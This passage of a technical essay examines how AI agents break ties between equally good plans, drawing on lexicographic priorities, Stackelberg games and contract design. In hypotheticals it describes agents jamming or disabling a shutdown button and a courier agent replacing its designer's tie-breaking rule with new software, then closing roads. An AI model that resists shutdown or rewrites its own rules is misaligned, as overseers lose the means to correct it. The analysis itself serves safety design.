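The designer could also set a limit for the second measure, such as accepting any plan under $40. About 159,000 of the million plans would then qualify, and the agent would need a third rule to choose among them. However many criteria the designer adds, the last one either has no limit or can leave a tie. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies a method that sets a threshold for every objective except the last, which the agent maximizes without limit. Drawing at random from the remaining plans, weighted by a trusted base distribution, would be a milder last step.

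An agent that puts safety first pushes its measure of safety to extremes before it considers reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has four moves, some of which carry a 10% risk of disaster. From one starting point, the agent gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer. From another, both directions are equally risky, so it chooses the higher reward. The agent will therefore maximize reward in any way that its measure of safety fails to penalize.

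Strict priority can also make the second measure irrelevant. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a literal rule against killing might prohibit driving. An agent that had to drive would take a route safer by one in a trillion, even if it took a week longer.

### When tolerance leads to a cycle

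One remedy is to treat options as tied if their values on the first measure differ by no more than some tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the first measure is the chance of an on-time delivery, and the second is a score for consideration toward other drivers.

| Plan | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 0.96 | 2 |
| C | 0.92 | 3 |

A and B differ by 0.04 on the first measure, so the agent chooses B over A for its higher second score. It chooses C over B for the same reason. But A and C differ by 0.08, which exceeds the tolerance, so the agent chooses A over C and its choices form a cycle.

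Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described this structure and looked for it in people. Eight Harvard undergraduates, selected because they seemed likely to show the pattern, chose between gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Six of them made cyclical choices. One explained that he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence of such cycles in people was still lacking, but a program that compares options this way will certainly produce the cycle.

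The cycle can leave the agent worse off. Suppose each exchange lowers the chance of an on-time delivery by 0.001. An agent that starts with A will exchange it for B, then C, then A again, and end up with its original plan but a 0.997 chance of on-time delivery instead of 1.

The agent's choice also depends on the order of the list. If the agent goes through the three plans in order, always keeping the better of its current plan and the next, it ends up with whichever plan comes last. With a longer list, it can lose far more than the tolerance. Suppose there are 26 plans whose chances of arriving on time fall from 1.00 to 0.00 in steps of 0.04, and each scores higher than the one before on the second measure. Every step is within the tolerance, so the agent ends up with the plan that has no chance of arriving on time.

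In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) instead measure the tolerance from the best available option. The agent discards every option that falls too far below the best, then applies the second measure to the rest.

| Plans available | Plans within 0.05 of the best | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A and B | B |
| A and B | A and B | B |
| B and C | B and C | C |
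| A and C | A | A |

The agent now makes a definite choice from the full menu, whatever the order of the list, and it never picks a plan more than 0.05 below the best one available. But its choice depends on plans it doesn't take. If somebody removes A, the agent switches from B to C, so anyone who controls the menu can steer it. In the last three rows, choices between pairs still form a cycle, so an agent that faces a series of offers isn't protected.

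The agent's own actions can also change which plans are available. If it gives up 0.05 at one step, it measures its tolerance at the next step from the best plan that remains, so over ten steps it could lose 0.50.

A fixed threshold avoids both problems. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "at most 20% slower than the fastest route", which depends on the options, with the fixed limit "within 30 minutes". If the courier agent counts every chance above 0.95 as 0.95, A and B tie on the first measure and C scores lower. The agent then ranks B first, A second and C third on every menu. But the designer has to know roughly what is achievable, because the agent just maximizes the first measure if no plan reaches the threshold, and chooses by the second measure alone if every plan exceeds it.

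### Leaders and followers

Economists have studied ties in leader-follower games, also called Stackelberg games, in which the leader commits to a strategy and the follower chooses the best reply. Several replies may be equally good for the follower but not for the leader. Theorists usually assume that the follower then picks the one the leader likes best.

Suppose an employer hires a human courier who can save $10 by closing the road but will lose $30 if an inspector comes. The employer announces that it will inspect a random fraction p of deliveries. On average, closing the road earns the courier

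10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p,

which is zero when p is 25%. Each inspection costs the employer $40, and each closure costs it $100.

| Inspection rate | Courier's average gain from closing | Employer's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | $0.40 | $109.60 |
| 25% | $0 | $10 or $110, depending on the tie |
| 26% | −$0.40 | $10.40 |
| 30% | −$2 | $12 |

The best inspection rate is 25% if the courier breaks ties in the employer's favour. Otherwise there is no best rate, because 25% fails and any higher rate can be improved by lowering it slightly, for example from 25.1% to 25.01%. Assuming favourable tie-breaking gives theorists a definite answer, and it hardly changes the cost here, since the employer can inspect slightly more often and avoid relying on how the courier breaks ties.

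*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) analyses games in which the leader can randomize in this way. The leader's possible payoffs can form an interval, but in almost all games they reduce to a single number. In those games, a leader facing an uncooperative follower can get as close as it likes to the payoff it would get from a cooperative one.

The strategy that achieves the ideal payoff is still fragile. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that in almost all games the leader has exactly one best commitment, which takes one of two forms. Either it involves no randomness and the follower has a single best reply, or it is random and the follower has another best reply that would hurt the leader. The employer's 25% is of the second kind. To save money, the employer reduces inspections to the point where the courier is indifferent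 between changing behaviour and not. Leaders who optimize therefore create ties even in games with randomly chosen payoffs.

The loss from an unfavourable reply is seldom tiny. Bulinski and colleagues show that if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random between −W and W, the chance of a fragile best commitment with a potential loss of at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/W.

An inspection rate just above 25% works only if the courier never makes small mistakes. If the courier might accept a loss of up to $2, the employer has to inspect more than 30% of deliveries. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) considers followers that may choose any nearly best reply, and finds that tie-breaking then matters again. In simulations for *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), where the follower's payoffs ranged from −1 to 1, a safety margin of up to 0.001 did not visibly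 reduce the leader's payoff. A margin of 0.01 reduced it by 2% to 3%, and a margin of 0.1 reduced it by 21% to 39%.

### When does a small payment secure the favourable reply?

In a contract, a principal pays an agent according to the outcome because it can't observe what the agent does. Models of contracts usually assume that an indifferent agent takes the action the principal prefers. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (2023) calls this assumption unreasonable in its setting with several agents, and adds recommended actions to the contract.

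Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, drop the assumption. Their agent may choose any action that leaves it less than δ worse off than its best one, even if that action is the worst of these for the principal. They protect the principal by shifting payments towards the principal's rewards, which gives the agent a share α of the principal's profit.

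To see why this works, suppose the agent switches from the intended action to one that lowers the principal's profit by L. Under the original contract, the agent couldn't gain from the switch. With the profit share, it loses at least αL. An agent that accepts only losses below δ will therefore reduce profit by less than δ/α. The principal also gives away a share α of a profit that is at most 1. If α = √δ, its total loss is at most

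2√δ − δ.

When δ is 0.01, the agent's share is 10% and the principal loses at most 0.19. When δ is 0.0001, the share is 1% and the loss is at most about 0.02. Both the share and the maximum loss approach zero as the agent's choices become more exact.

The payment works because it makes the agent care slightly about what the principal wants, but it can't do this for anything the contract doesn't measure. If the courier's employer earned the same profit whether or not the road was closed, a share of that profit would leave the courier's two best plans tied.

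In other cases, the leader can see the difference but can't adjust the follower's incentives in the right way. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, give an example with four sites and one patrol. The patrol can protect sites 1, 2 and 3 together or site 4 alone. A successful attack on the first three sites earns the attacker 1, 2 or 3, and a failed attack costs the same amount. If the patrol spends a fraction x of its time at these sites, an attacker expects

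- 1 − 2x from site 1,
- 2(1 − 2x) from site 2,
- 3(1 − 2x) from site 3.

The defender wants an attack on site 2, where it gains 100 if it catches the attacker and loses nothing if it doesn't. But site 2 is never the attacker's only best target. The attacker does better at site 3 when 1 − 2x is positive and at site 1 when it is negative.

| Patrol's time at sites 1 to 3 | Attacker's best target | Defender's expected payoff |
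|---|---|---|
| Slightly under 50% | Site 3 | About 0 |
| Exactly 50% | Sites 1, 2 and 3 tie | 50 if the attacker picks site 2, otherwise 0 |
| Slightly over 50% | Site 1 | About 0 |
| Slightly over 64.3% | Site 4 | About 8.8 |

The standard method gives a strategy of 50% and a predicted payoff of 50, but no small adjustment to that strategy can guarantee that payoff. The defender can guarantee at most about 8.8, by using a quite different strategy.

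The general condition, which Guo and colleagues adapt from von Stengel and Zamir, is that the leader must have some strategy that makes the reply it wants the follower's only best one. The leader can then break the tie by playing its preferred strategy almost all the time and the other strategy occasionally. This remedy is unavailable if no such strategy exists. In ten sets of randomly generated games with three or five patrols, the standard method overestimated what the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of cases. The problem largely disappears if patrols may skip any site on their route, because the defender can then leave one site slightly less protected without affecting the others.

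The same condition applies to the shutdown button of Soares and colleagues. Their correction term cancels any penalty in the agent's shutdown goal, so only a penalty in its normal goal can make the agent strictly prefer leaving the button alone to jamming it.

### Would an agent keep its rule?

Suppose the courier agent's programmers make it hire the backup whenever that plan ties with closing a road. The agent then finds faster software that would raise its chance of an on-time delivery from 0.99 to 0.9900001, but that breaks ties alphabetically. An agent that maximizes this chance will install the software and start closing roads, because the old rule added nothing to its expected utility and any gain is enough reason to replace it.

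If an agent gains nothing by installing software that replaces its tie-breaking rule, then keeping and replacing the rule are tied, and the current rule determines which option the agent takes. An agent that breaks ties alphabetically would choose "change the rule" over "keep the rule". If an agent instead tosses a fair coin and can change its rule for free once a day, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still having its original rule after ten days.

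A secondary criterion is more durable if the agent applies it to every decision, including decisions about its own software. An agent that cares about other drivers after punctuality can foresee that the alphabetical rule would be worse for them, so it will refuse to switch to that rule if its punctuality would stay the same. It will still switch if doing so makes it even slightly more punctual. A fixed threshold removes that incentive too. If the agent counts any chance of being on time above 0.95 as 0.95, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.9900001 makes no difference to it, and it chooses based on its concern for other drivers.

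The same reasoning applies when an agent builds other agents. A courier agent that maximizes punctuality has no reason to pass its tie-breaking rule on to a subordinate, and it has reason to install the standard library function instead if that is quicker. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends its guarantee to agents that create others by making safety part of what the agents value. It also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever violate the safety requirements, although checks over a limited period are feasible.

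### How to expose a hidden rule

An engineer can look for accidental tie-breaking rules by making changes that shouldn't affect a choice based on the agent's goal.

| Test | What a changed choice suggests |
|---|---|
| Reorder or rename the options | The agent uses list position or labels |
| List one option twice | The agent draws uniformly from the list |
| Change the random seed | The agent draws at random |
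| Change the numerical precision | Rounding separates options that should tie |
| Remove an option the agent didn't choose | The agent measures a tolerance from the best option available |

A program generates its random choices from a number called the seed. If it always starts from the same seed, it makes the same choices in every run, so a random draw can look like a fixed preference. The engineer can check for rounding errors by repeating a calculation with exact fractions, which give the same total whatever order they are added in.

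An unchanged result is weaker evidence than a changed one, because repeated runs can miss a rare plan. If the agent closes the road in 1% of its draws, an engineer needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a closure. For a plan with a probability of one in a million, the engineer needs about three million runs.

Listing the whole optimal set avoids this problem, because the list includes plans that the current rule has never selected. Holtman's simulator listed the set and showed that disabling its button was equally optimal for an agent. The list should also include near-ties, since a rounding error can exclude a plan that is actually tied.

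When the set of optimal plans is too large to read, a program can search it for the plan that scores worst on a separate measure of harm. This is the same worst-case assumption as supposing that a follower breaks ties against the leader. If even the worst plan is acceptable, the agent can use any tie-breaking rule, or later switch to another. The search can find only harms that the separate measure includes, so a person should also read a random sample of the plans. The courier agent's optimal set has only two plans, and anyone who read them would notice that one closes a road.
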